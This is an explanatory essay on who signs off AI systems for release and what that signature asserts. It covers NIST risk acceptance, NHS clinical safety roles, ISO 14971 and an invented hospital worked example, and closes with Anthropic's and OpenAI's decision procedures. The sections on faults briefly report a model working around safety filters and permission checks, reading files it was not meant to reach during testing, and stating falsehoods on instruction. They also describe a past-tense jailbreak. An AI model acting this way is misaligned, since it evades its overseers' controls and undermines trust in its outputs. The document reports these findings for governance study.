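# Human approval of AI systems: what a named sign-off achieves and where it fails

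## What it means to approve an AI system

Before a company releases an AI system, or a hospital or bank starts using one, somebody has to decide to allow it. An approval, or sign-off, records that decision. In it, an authorised person states that others may use the system for a stated purpose and under stated conditions. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, which is software that can write text, produce computer code and carry out tasks on a computer, and the small group of leading companies known as frontier AI developers. The people who approve these systems know that the systems have faults, and developers commonly publish an account of them on the day of release.

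A public swimming pool can illustrate the main terms. Suppose the lifeguard cannot see one corner of the deep end from the chair. The staff have recorded this, but nobody can move the chair before spring. The blind corner is a known limitation, a fault that somebody has found and described but not removed. The staff post a second lifeguard beside it, but that lifeguard may look away, and the pool may have another hazard that nobody has spotted. The residual risk is the danger that remains after the safeguards, including any from unspotted hazards. The release decision is the choice of whether, how and on what conditions to let people in. Here, it is to open the pool on Saturday to adults only. The manager who signs the opening sheet is the approver, the named person who makes that decision. By signing, she accepts the residual risk, even if the sheet has no line for it.

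### From a trained model to a decision

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, developers collect and clean data, then train a model on it for weeks or months. They then refine the model for its intended work, alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Next they build a system by combining the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and a filter that blocks harmful material. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5.

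An approval concerns the whole system, and the software around the model can change the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on how it tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and what it found, describes two products with identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. It relaxed some of those safeguards in Mythos 5.1 and limited direct access to people and organisations it had vetted. Because their safeguards and access differ, the two products are separate things to approve, even though they share a model.

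Developers test a system in several ways before release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. For the two Claude products, Anthropic also ran trials of how far the model could help people develop biological or chemical weapons, and considered outside testers' findings in its launch decision. Developers then add safeguards and reassess the risk, a loop that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) traces to older safety standards. The developer compares the risk with criteria it set beforehand and, if the risk is too high, adds safeguards and reassesses. If the risk is still too high, it adds more, halts the release or, if the system is already out, recalls it. The loop stops when the risk is acceptable, which rarely means zero. Older industries often sort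 risks into those that nothing can justify, those that an operator must reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and those low enough to leave alone.

After testing Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic had its subject experts write up their findings and then asked for comments inside the company. The write-up then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks, for a final determination of how the new model changed its published risk assessment. Under an earlier version of the policy, the write-up also included a recommendation on deployment. The criteria also change, as Anthropic has revised the policy seven times since September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). A determination about risk also differs slightly from a decision to release, since the same assessment can inform other choices, such as whether to continue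 training the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a simpler version of the last step from Amazon's policy, in which senior leaders review the evaluation of the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision".

The choice is often wider than go or no-go, and it comes up more than once. Early signs during the training of Mythos Preview pointed to unusually strong abilities, so Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff got access on February 24, 2026. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to a small number of partner organisations for defensive work and withheld it from the public. Anthropic said its formal risk policy did not require this restriction, so the grounds for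 a release decision can lie partly outside the written criteria.

Outsiders know far less about a company's decisions to use its AI systems internally than about its decisions to launch them publicly. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that rules for internal use may be largely absent, although the most advanced systems are often used internally first. Public launches also had little outside control when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared. The report found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

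### Why the faults are still there on the day

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it fails they can look for the faulty line. A general-purpose model's behaviour instead results from training, in which an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of weights in response to the model's mistakes. The training target is often only a stand-in for the real aim. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word in a text when its developer wants a helpful and accurate assistant. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. A developer who finds a fault can train against it or add a filter, but can seldom find and remove the part responsible. No one can yet offer the kind of numerical guarantee that engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to provide.

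Testing also covers only a small sample of what people will do with the system, so it can miss rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs at random in one use out of 10,000. The chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which is about 90 per cent for 1,000 tests. A developer would need roughly 30,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, while a product with a million uses a day would produce the fault about 100 times daily. Faults this rare do occur. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses.

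Even this calculation overstates what testing can show, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they often do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In another study, models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the difference.

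Developers could reduce some other faults further, but only by making something else worse. The filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless cybersecurity work, and Anthropic deliberately kept them broad while it tried to make them more accurate. Loosening them would help both legitimate users and attackers. Similarly, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. An approver who waits for a version without such trade-offs will probably never approve one.

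Anthropic therefore released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 with several known problems. The model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also more likely to follow instructions to state falsehoods that it judged to be low in harm. During outside testing, it exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Anthropic released the model after judging that, with safeguards in place, the risk of it helping someone make a known biological or chemical weapon was low "but still not negligible".

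Such a list covers only part of the residual risk, because it can't include faults that nobody has found. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and it acknowledged that it was not confident it had found every such problem.

The approver also has to make one decision about many different risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' policies tend to judge risks one at a time and often omit, or leave implicit, how to combine them. The financial damage from a cyberattack, the deaths from a weapon and the harm of discrimination have no common unit. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block a release. Older industries sometimes let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another, but there is little research on whether such methods suit frontier AI. The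 approver therefore has to use judgement to decide how to weigh the risks together, and may do so without noticing.

### Systems, outputs and monitoring

"Human approval" can also mean approving a single piece of an AI system's work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's own figures that AI now generates 75 per cent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. The decision to put the coding system into use was separate and covered all the code it would go on to write.

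Approving a system requires different evidence from checking a single output. Someone who checks an output can often compare it with an outside source. Li and colleagues give the example of invented references, which appeared in about one in 277 biomedical papers early in 2026. A reader cannot detect an invented reference from the paper alone, but can do so by searching the literature. The person who approves a system for writing papers cannot run such a search, because the papers do not exist yet. That person has to judge how often the system will invent a reference, whether users will notice, and whether the remaining errors are tolerable for the purpose.

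Unlike approval, monitoring starts once the system is in use and continues for as long as people use it. The people who monitor the system look for signs of trouble and step in when they find them. Their findings may lead the approver to tighten the conditions or withdraw the system.

Writers on oversight have names for these roles, but the names fit loosely. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes a human in command, who holds ultimate authority over a system, from a human in the loop, who reviews or corrects its outputs as they come, and a human on the loop, who supervises a system that runs by itself. Approving a whole system fits best under command. But the paper's example of command is a researcher who accepts, changes or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial. That is a check on outputs, so it is safer to ask what a given decision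 covers than to rely on the label.

Li and colleagues distinguish more clearly between who checks and how often, and who may set or change the system's goal and sign it off. How often to check depends partly on how reliable each step is. If each step of a long task has a 0.95 probability of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, then the probability that 13 steps in a row are all right is 0.95^13, or about 51 per cent. A designer who wants at least an even chance of no errors between checks would therefore need to check at least every 13 steps. Machines can carry out such checks once people have validated them, but authority over the goal stays with people or institutions. According to Li and colleagues, whoever signs off needs evidence, time and the power to act.

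The same paper contains a proof that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will keep to a fixed goal forever. This rules out a universal test that an approver could run once before release instead of monitoring the system afterwards. The proof relies on specially constructed programs, so it does not show that any particular product is impossible to assess.

Much of the evidence about human judgement comes from people who check single outputs, and it applies only partly to people who approve whole systems. A person who checks hundreds of outputs a week can grow bored or careless, but can also learn from mistakes that come to light quickly. An approver decides rarely, usually from other people's summaries, and may wait months to find out whether the decision was sound. A careless approval can also do more harm than a careless check, because it exposes every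 later user to the same fault instead of letting through one bad output.

Named sign-off on decisions of this kind is much older than AI. In many places, a licensed engineer must stamp a personal seal on the plans for a bridge or building before construction can begin, which makes the engineer professionally responsible for them. In the US government, a senior official must accept the risk of a computer system in writing before an agency puts it into operation.

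People usually expect a named sign-off to make a system safer, because a person who must sign will look harder and sometimes refuse. They also expect it to make someone accountable, meaning that person can be made to explain the decision and face consequences for it. Either is possible without the other. An approver may be fully answerable for a release that the signature did nothing to improve, and a good review may catch a dangerous fault whoever signs. Which of these a sign-off achieves, if any, depends on what the approver signs, knows and is able to stop.

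## What the signature asserts

A person can do up to four things by signing an approval form. The signer may attest to facts, such as that the system made six errors in 1,000 tests. The signer may confirm that people followed a procedure, such as having two doctors mark every test. The signer may give staff permission to use a system they could not use before. And the signer may accept the residual risk for the organisation, which means deciding to go ahead despite that risk and answering for the decision.

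A sign-off that attests to a fact or confirms that a procedure was followed is a statement, and it can be false. If the signer is giving permission or accepting a risk, the sign-off is a decision, and the signer may lack the authority to make it or may decide badly. Many forms have only one line, marked "approved by", and the person who signs it may have a different act in mind from the person who later relies on it.

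### Where the four acts come apart

A tester who follows every step of the test plan can truthfully confirm the procedure, yet the error count will be wrong if the patient records used as the answer key contain mistakes. A tester can also skip the required second marking and still report the right count. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a similar problem in its proposed control on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Before an agent may take a risky action, several independent services must each sign a statement, for instance that a piece of software has passed its tests. A central program can check who signed, that the statement concerns this particular action, and that it has not expired, but it cannot check that the statement is true. The design controls single actions, not the release of whole systems, but an approver who reads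 a signed test report has the same difficulty.

The person who vouches for the facts about an AI system need not be the person who permits its use. An outside testing firm can vouch for its results but can't authorize nurses to log in, and the manager who authorizes them may have no first-hand knowledge of the tests.

The difference between vouching for facts and accepting risk is harder to see when the person vouching is an insider. A senior engineer who ran the tests herself may know the faults better than anyone and think the risk is worth taking, but she cannot accept it unless the organisation has given her the authority to expose its patients or its money to it. If she lacks that authority and a colleague treats her signature on the test report as approval, the organisation will release a system whose risk nobody with authority accepted.

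Confirming that a procedure was followed isn't the same as giving permission either. A quality manager may tick every box and the director may still refuse, perhaps because the hospital has too few staff to check the system's work. In an epidemic, the director might allow a system onto the wards before the review is complete. Completing the procedure also doesn't make a risk acceptable. The procedure may require measuring the residual risk, and the measurement may show that the risk is far too high.

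Permission and risk acceptance are the hardest pair to separate because the same person usually gives both with one signature. In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, the central program lets an agent put new code into use if the code passes its tests, the tests cover at least 80 per cent of it, two reviewers have approved it, and a scan has found no serious security flaws. The program can give permission thousands of times, but whoever chose 80 per cent instead of 95 accepted the risk, perhaps months earlier. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves the choice of rule to the organisation, so an organisation that automates its permissions still needs to record who accepted the risk the rule allows.

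### The official who accepts the risk

The US government's procedure for approving computer systems gives these acts to different people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes the guidance, describes the steps in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, Revision 2, 2018).

An assessor first tests the system's safeguards and reports the weaknesses and their severity. The system's owner, who is responsible for running it, can respond by disputing a finding or describing a repair, but cannot change what the assessor wrote. The owner then sends the authorising official the security and privacy plans, the assessor's report, a plan for dealing with open weaknesses, and a summary. The official is a senior person who usually controls the system's budget or runs the work it supports. The official consults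 the organisation's head of risk, determines how large the risk is, chooses which weaknesses staff must reduce, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Only the authorising official can accept that risk. The official may appoint a representative to do almost everything else, including coordinating the review and analysing the risk, but the representative cannot make the final decision or sign it. In a federal agency, a contractor cannot be the authorising official. NIST wants the official to be senior enough to understand the risk and take it on. Seniority also helps in practice, because an official who controls the budget can pay for a repair or do without the system, and a deputy often can do neither.

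The rule specifies who must decide but not how carefully, so an official can comply after reading only the summary. NIST also has the authorising official decide how independent the assessor must be, within any limits set by law or policy. This gives the person who needs the system for their own work some control over the assessor's independence.

There are three ways to handle each weakness the assessor finds. Staff may repair it before the official decides. They may schedule the repair in what NIST calls a plan of action and milestones, which lists the tasks, resources, intermediate steps and completion dates. Or the official may accept the weakness as residual risk, in which case it needs no entry in the plan. It stays in the assessor's report, and staff watch for changes that would make it more serious, but nobody has a deadline for fixing it. This matters for AI because developers often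 cannot remove a fault they have found. An approver who still wants a repair can accept the risk for now and keep the fault in the plan, with a completion date.

The official can make one of four decisions:

- **Authorisation to operate** allows a system to run for a set period under stated conditions.
- **Common control authorisation** covers a safeguard that several systems share, such as the locks and guards at a data centre.
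- **Authorisation to use** allows one organisation to adopt a system that another has already authorised.
- **Denial of authorisation** keeps a system out of operation or, if it is already running, stops it.

The official who grants an authorisation to operate may limit the number of users, the hours of use or the functions that are switched on, and may require extra logging. NIST gives the example of a short authorisation that lets staff test a system in live use before every safeguard is in place. The official can also withdraw an authorisation.

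Authorisation to use is the closest match for an organisation that buys an AI system from someone else. The customer's official reads the provider's package and considers how old the evidence is and whether the system will run in a similar setting. If the package is too thin, the official can ask for more tests or add safeguards. The official then signs a separate statement of risk acceptance, with the same responsibility as an official authorising a system from scratch. This statement covers the risk of using the system with the customer's own information, since the provider's official has already accepted the risk of offering it. Under NIST's scheme, a federal body must have authorised the system first, so a developer's own decision to launch is not enough.

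Several officials may also authorise a system jointly. They then share responsibility for it, and the authorisation lasts only while they agree.

For an authorisation to operate, the official must state in writing the decision, its conditions, an expiry date or review schedule, and any events that would bring the review forward. An authorisation to use is shorter and needs a statement of risk acceptance and any triggers for a review, but no expiry date. Neither has to include the official's reasons or an estimate of the harm.

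The framework has a larger gap for AI because it covers only security and privacy risks. A system can have strong passwords and encryption and still leave a drug out of a patient's letter. An agency that relied on this process alone could authorise the system properly without ever examining the fault most likely to hurt someone.

### The clinician who signs for patient safety

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for managing the risk that health IT will harm patients. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make a system, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organisations that use it. Both require the organisation to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered health or care professional. The officer approves two main documents. The hazard log lists the ways the system could harm a patient, the size of each risk and the measures against it. The safety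 case sets out the argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

Because there are two standards, a system can have two officers. The manufacturer's officer knows how the product works but has not seen the ward. The hospital's officer knows, for example, that the ward is short of staff at night or that its doctors already use another program to record allergies. The manufacturer must tell the hospital about any safety measure it leaves to the hospital, which must then assess the measure and put it in place. If the manufacturer's safety case depends on a doctor reading every draft, the hospital's officer has to find out whether that will happen.

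NHS England wrote in its 2026 consultation, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, that Clinical Safety Officers "provide clinical sign-off that the technology can be used safely in practice". The officer who signs does not necessarily accept the risk. Under the policy of RDaSH, an NHS trust in the north of England, the chief executive or the director of health informatics appoints the officer and authorises the system's use, "accepting any residual clinical risk on behalf of the organisation". The officer gives a professional judgement about safety, so a single "approved by" line would hide any disagreement between the officer and the executive.

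The standards have less legal force than some official wording suggests. The versions in force date from 2018, and health and care bodies have a duty only to "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Yet the consultation describes them as mandatory, and the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, which is guidance for NHS buyers, describes compliance as legally required. Parliament has created stronger powers since 2018, according to NHS England's background material for the consultation. Since July 2025 the law has allowed for standards that organisations must comply with, and since February 2026 those duties can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards, but the duty attached to the 2018 versions has not changed.

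The standards cover health IT in general, so a hospital must still follow them when a product contains AI, but they contain too little about AI. NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and all of them identified important gaps, including the governance of AI. They also found the existing checks on compliance insufficient. According to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS England consulted from 29 June to 11 September 2026 on whether the Clinical Safety Officer role should remain, whether people without a professional registration should be able to hold it, and whether the guidance should extend to AI. For now, an officer who signs for an AI system has to work out what counts as adequate evidence with little help from the standards.

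### Adding up the risks that remain

A hazard log lists risks one by one, but a system with many small risks can still be dangerous. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to judge the overall residual risk, meaning all the remaining risks taken together.

van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, explains why it is not enough to find each risk acceptable. He led the international working group responsible for the standard. Several small risks may add up to an unexpectedly large one. The manufacturer may also have relied on one safety measure to control two risks, which may look adequate for each risk but not for both. A doctor's check of an AI draft is often such a measure, since the same tired doctor has to catch the missing drug, the wrong dose and the invented diagnosis.

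ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) requires the manufacturer to write a plan at the start, setting out its method for judging the overall risk and its criteria for accepting that risk. This makes it harder to change the criteria after seeing the results. But the standard sets no acceptable level of risk. Top management decides how to set the criteria, taking account of the law, existing standards, current good practice and the known concerns of the people affected. Two manufacturers could follow the standard correctly and reach different decisions about the same product.

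The manufacturer then weighs the overall risk against the benefits of using the device. If the risk is too high, it can add safety measures, change the device or narrow its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of these is enough, it must abandon development. ISO defines a benefit as an improvement in someone's health, in the management of patients or in public health. Saving money therefore doesn't count, although saving a doctor's time might if it leads to better care. NIST, by contrast, tells its authorising officials to balance security and privacy against "mission and business needs". An approver following ISO and one following NIST could agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about what may justify it.

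Once the manufacturer has accepted the overall risk, it must tell users about any significant residual risks so that they can decide whether to use the device for a particular patient. Van Vroonhoven distinguishes this disclosure from a safety instruction, which tells users how to reduce a risk. Users need both the disclosure ("The system sometimes omits a medication change") and the instruction ("Compare the draft with the medication chart").

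Before the product goes on sale, people with the appropriate authority sign a risk management report. Their signature mainly confirms that the manufacturer carried out its plan, although the review must also establish that the overall residual risk is acceptable. The standard requires suitable clinical professionals to take part, but the AI and Digital Regulations Service points out that it does not require a Clinical Safety Officer. The standard also does not cover a doctor's decision to use the device on a given patient.

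### A worked example: 40,000 discharge summaries

In an invented example, a hospital trust wants an AI system to draft its discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines the patient should now take. The system would draft 40,000 a year, and a clinician would check and sign each one. To test it, the trust has it draft summaries for 1,000 randomly chosen past adult hospital stays. Pharmacists compare the drafts with the records and find that six omit a change to the patient's medication and none omits an allergy.

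The best estimate of the medication fault rate is 6 in 1,000, or 0.6 per cent. At 40,000 drafts a year, that would mean 240 drafts with a medication change missing.

Another 1,000 stays might have produced three omissions, or ten. The approver therefore also needs to know how bad the true rate could be. A common way to find out is to look for the highest rate, *p*, at which a trial would still produce six or fewer omissions 5 per cent of the time:

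P(6 or fewer) = Σ C(1000, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(1000 − *k*) = 0.05, where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to 6.

Here C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 1,000 drafts contain the fault. The solution, *p* ≈ 0.0118 or about 1.2 per cent, is a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of finding six or fewer faulty drafts in 1,000 would have been less than 5 per cent. Over 40,000 drafts, the bound comes to about 470 omissions a year, almost twice the best estimate.

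The clinician's check should catch many of these. If it catches 80 per cent, the number missed is 240 × 0.2 = 48 a year on the best estimate and about 94 at the upper bound.

The 80 per cent catch rate also needs evidence. Suppose the trust deliberately left a medication change out of each of 20 drafts and clinicians caught 16, or 80 per cent. With so few drafts, the true catch rate could be as low as about 60 per cent at the same level of confidence. Clinicians would then miss 40 per cent of the 240 omissions, or 96 a year instead of 48. The small trial of the clinicians adds as much uncertainty as the larger trial of the AI system.

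The allergy fault needs a different calculation, because zero omissions in 1,000 drafts does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives 1,000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 per cent. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* tests with no failures. The system could therefore omit an allergy in up to 120 of the trust's drafts a year before anyone checks them.

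A missed allergy can kill, so this fault may deserve more attention than the one the pharmacists counted, even though nobody saw it. The trust should not reduce the 120 to 24 by assuming that clinicians will also catch 80 per cent of missing allergies, because it planted only missing medication changes and clinicians may be better or worse at noticing missing allergies. The trust could test another 2,000 drafts. If none omitted an allergy, the bound would fall to 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent, which is 40 drafts a year.

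These figures count faulty letters, not injured patients. Van Vroonhoven suggests splitting the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. The 48 letters belong to the first part. Some patients will notice the mistake, and some family doctors will call the hospital. Others may restart a blood-thinning drug that the hospital had stopped because of bleeding. The 1,000 tests don't show how often each of these happens, so the Clinical Safety Officer has to judge it from other sources.

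It is also hard to say whether 48 is too many without knowing how many medication changes clinicians omit when they write the letters themselves. If the trust has never counted these omissions, it should do so before deciding. All the calculations assume next year's patients will resemble those in the tests. The tests covered only adults, so they provide no bound for children.

### The approval record

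The evidence could support the following record. The names, dates and conditions are also invented.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| System and version | DraftNote 4.1, with the same model, instructions and link to patient records that the trust tested |
| Approved use | Drafting discharge summaries for adult inpatients, for a clinician to check and sign |
| Not approved | Use for children, or sending any summary without a clinician's check |
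| Known limitation | Omits some medication changes: 6 in 1,000 tests, or about 240 drafts a year before checks (95 per cent upper bound about 470) |
| Possible fault not seen | Omitted allergies: none in 1,000 tests, but up to 0.3 per cent, or 120 drafts a year before checks, is consistent with that result |
| Safeguard relied on | The clinician's check, which caught 16 of 20 planted medication omissions. At 80 per cent, about 48 a year get through (about 94 at the upper bound above). At 60 per cent, about 96 of the expected 240 get through. The trust has not measured the catch rate for allergies |
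| Conditions | The screen shows the medication chart and allergy list beside every draft. Pharmacists check 500 signed summaries a month and call a review if they find three or more omitted medication changes |
| Open work | The trust tests 2,000 more drafts for omitted allergies, and the supplier adds an automatic allergy check, both by 31 March 2027 |
| Expiry | 14 January 2028, or earlier if the version changes |
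| Test results | J. Moran, lead pharmacist, attests that the results are accurate |
| Procedure | S. Whitlock, quality manager, confirms that the trust followed its test and review plan |
| Clinical sign-off | Dr R. Osei, Clinical Safety Officer, approves the hazard log and safety case |
| Permission and risk acceptance | M. Hartley, chief executive, authorises the approved use and accepts the stated residual risk for the trust, under its clinical safety policy, on 15 January 2027 |

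The audit condition shows why such a record needs numbers. If 48 faulty letters get through in 40,000, pharmacists who check 500 letters a month should find 0.6 faulty ones on average. Finding three in one month would be surprising enough to justify a review. If the trust had asked them to check only 20 letters a month, they would find an omission about once every eight months even if clinicians had stopped catching any. A complete failure of the safeguard could therefore go unnoticed for most of a year.

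A small organisation may not have four people to sign. NIST allows one person to fill several roles if this creates no conflict of interest. A separate line for each act still helps, because it makes clear to the signer that they are accepting the risk as well as reporting the tests. When more people sign, the pharmacist may assume that the executive will think about the risk, while the executive assumes that the pharmacist already has. Hartley's line therefore has to state plainly that the chief executive accepts the risk, whatever the others have signed.

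### What the chief executive has and has not asserted

Hartley has decided, on the evidence in the record, that the trust may use this version for this purpose under these conditions, and that the remaining risk is acceptable to the trust. Signing also implies that Hartley understands the findings. NIST explicitly requires its authorising officials to review and understand the assessor's findings before they accept the risk.

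Hartley has not claimed to know firsthand that the test results are correct. If Moran miscounted, Moran's statement is false and Hartley has made a decision based on bad evidence. Hartley has not promised that at most 48 faulty letters will get through, because 48 is an estimate and even the upper bound could be too low. Hartley also has not approved any particular letter, the next version of the software, or its use at another hospital. Another hospital may have different patients and less time for checking, and its own executive would have to accept the risk.

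The patients have not accepted the risk either, and most of them will never see the record. ISO notes that people judge a risk partly by whether they chose it and whether they could have avoided it, so a patient may reasonably object to a risk that the trust found acceptable.

Part of the confusion between "approved" and "safe" comes from ISO 14971, which defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Under that definition, a system that omits 48 medication changes a year is safe if the risk meets the organisation's criteria, and it would stop being safe if the organisation tightened them, even if the software had not changed. A patient or a newly arrived doctor who hears that the trust has approved the system as safe will probably assume the letters are right. The doctor might then check them less carefully, and the figure of 48 depends on that check. The trust would do better to tell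 its staff that it has approved the system for drafting, that the drafts sometimes leave out medication changes, and that nobody yet knows how often they leave out allergies.

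## Who makes the final decision at frontier AI developers

Anyone who reads the invented hospital's record can see that M. Hartley accepted the risk. Large AI developers instead publish a policy that assigns the decision to a job or a group, and a long report on the tests for each major model. An outsider has to read the two together to work out who approved a release.

The policies deal only with extreme risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model that gives bad advice about medicines could harm many people one at a time without coming near either threshold. OpenAI handles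 smaller harms through other safety work, so a decision that satisfies these policies gives little information about everyday faults.

### Anthropic: two executives decide and the Board hears afterwards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and that version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The procedure centres on a Risk Report, which covers all the company's publicly available models and its most worrying internal ones.

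At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report and other staff comment on it, as they did with the write-up on Mythos Preview. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for criticism too, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) also contains its own model Claude's review of part of the assessment. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive (CEO) and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development and deployment plans that depend on it may go ahead.

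They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the staff's comments to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. So ordinarily neither body has to agree before a release. The policy doesn't give either body a specific power to reverse the decision, although a company's board can normally overrule its executives. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly on training, test results and safeguards, so they may hear of a problem earlier. They can also request an outside review of a Risk Report.

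As an exception, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway, an argument Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. To take invented figures, suppose other companies' models already create a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year, and a new Anthropic model would raise it to 5.1 per cent. The increase of 0.1 percentage points may look acceptable, but the public faces a risk of 5.1 per cent. If ten developers each reasoned this way about a similar model, they could together add a full percentage point without anyone approving the total. An executive under commercial pressure could use the argument for almost any release, so there is good reason to require approval from people further from the daily business.

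Somebody has to recognise that the exception applies. The Board and the Trust must approve when marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, but the policy doesn't define a major role. Anthropic lists "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" among the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties. So the Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise make the decision, may also judge whether the Board has to be involved.

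Approving a Risk Report also differs from approving a model. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of launches, so a new model can come out between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", which is the clearest rule for a launch between reports. The policy does not specify whether the CEO must also approve each of these launches.

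The procedure also has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two approvers. Its wording seems to require approval from both, so the Responsible Scaling Officer could in principle hold up a release by refusing. But the officer works for the company that the other approver runs.

If Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given anything learned since. The August report has a section on the review that takes place before internal deployment. Outsiders can therefore read about decisions that most developers keep private, though only after the model has been in use for some time.

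The two executives can propose changes to the policy, but only the Board can approve them, in consultation with the Trust. This matters because lowering the standard a model has to meet can have the same effect as approving a model that falls short of it.

### OpenAI: the CEO decides and an advisory group recommends

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model that falls under its Preparedness Framework. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold. "High" means the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. "Critical" means it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. If the results are unclear,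 the group can ask for deeper research, such as testing by human experts.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Staff describe the safeguards in a second document, the Safeguards Report, which must cover how well they work, the residual risk and any notable gaps in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more safeguard tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI expects the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

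The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. That person makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and decides whether to release. Permission and risk acceptance, in the sense used for the hospital, therefore belong to one person, while the Safety Advisory Group supplies a professional judgement much as the Clinical Safety Officer does.

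The group has no veto. Under the framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by refusing to finish its work. Leadership also picks the chair and appoints the members for one-year terms that it can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group's recommendation may differ from the majority's view. These rules let the company act quickly in an emergency, but members who advise against a release are advising the person who appointed them.

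OpenAI's Board sits above the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full Board can reverse a decision or require a different course. This is a stronger written power than Anthropic's Board has over an ordinary Risk Report. But it has an effect only if directors learn of a problem and act on it, and by then the model may be in use. OpenAI can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo an attack already carried out with the model's help or recall copies of weights it has let people download.

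Under OpenAI's framework, the CEO may release a model even if the group's chair concludes that its safeguards are too weak. There would be an internal record of the disagreement, because OpenAI has to document the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but the public has no equivalent right. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but the framework does not require it to publish the group's recommendation or the name of the person who decided.

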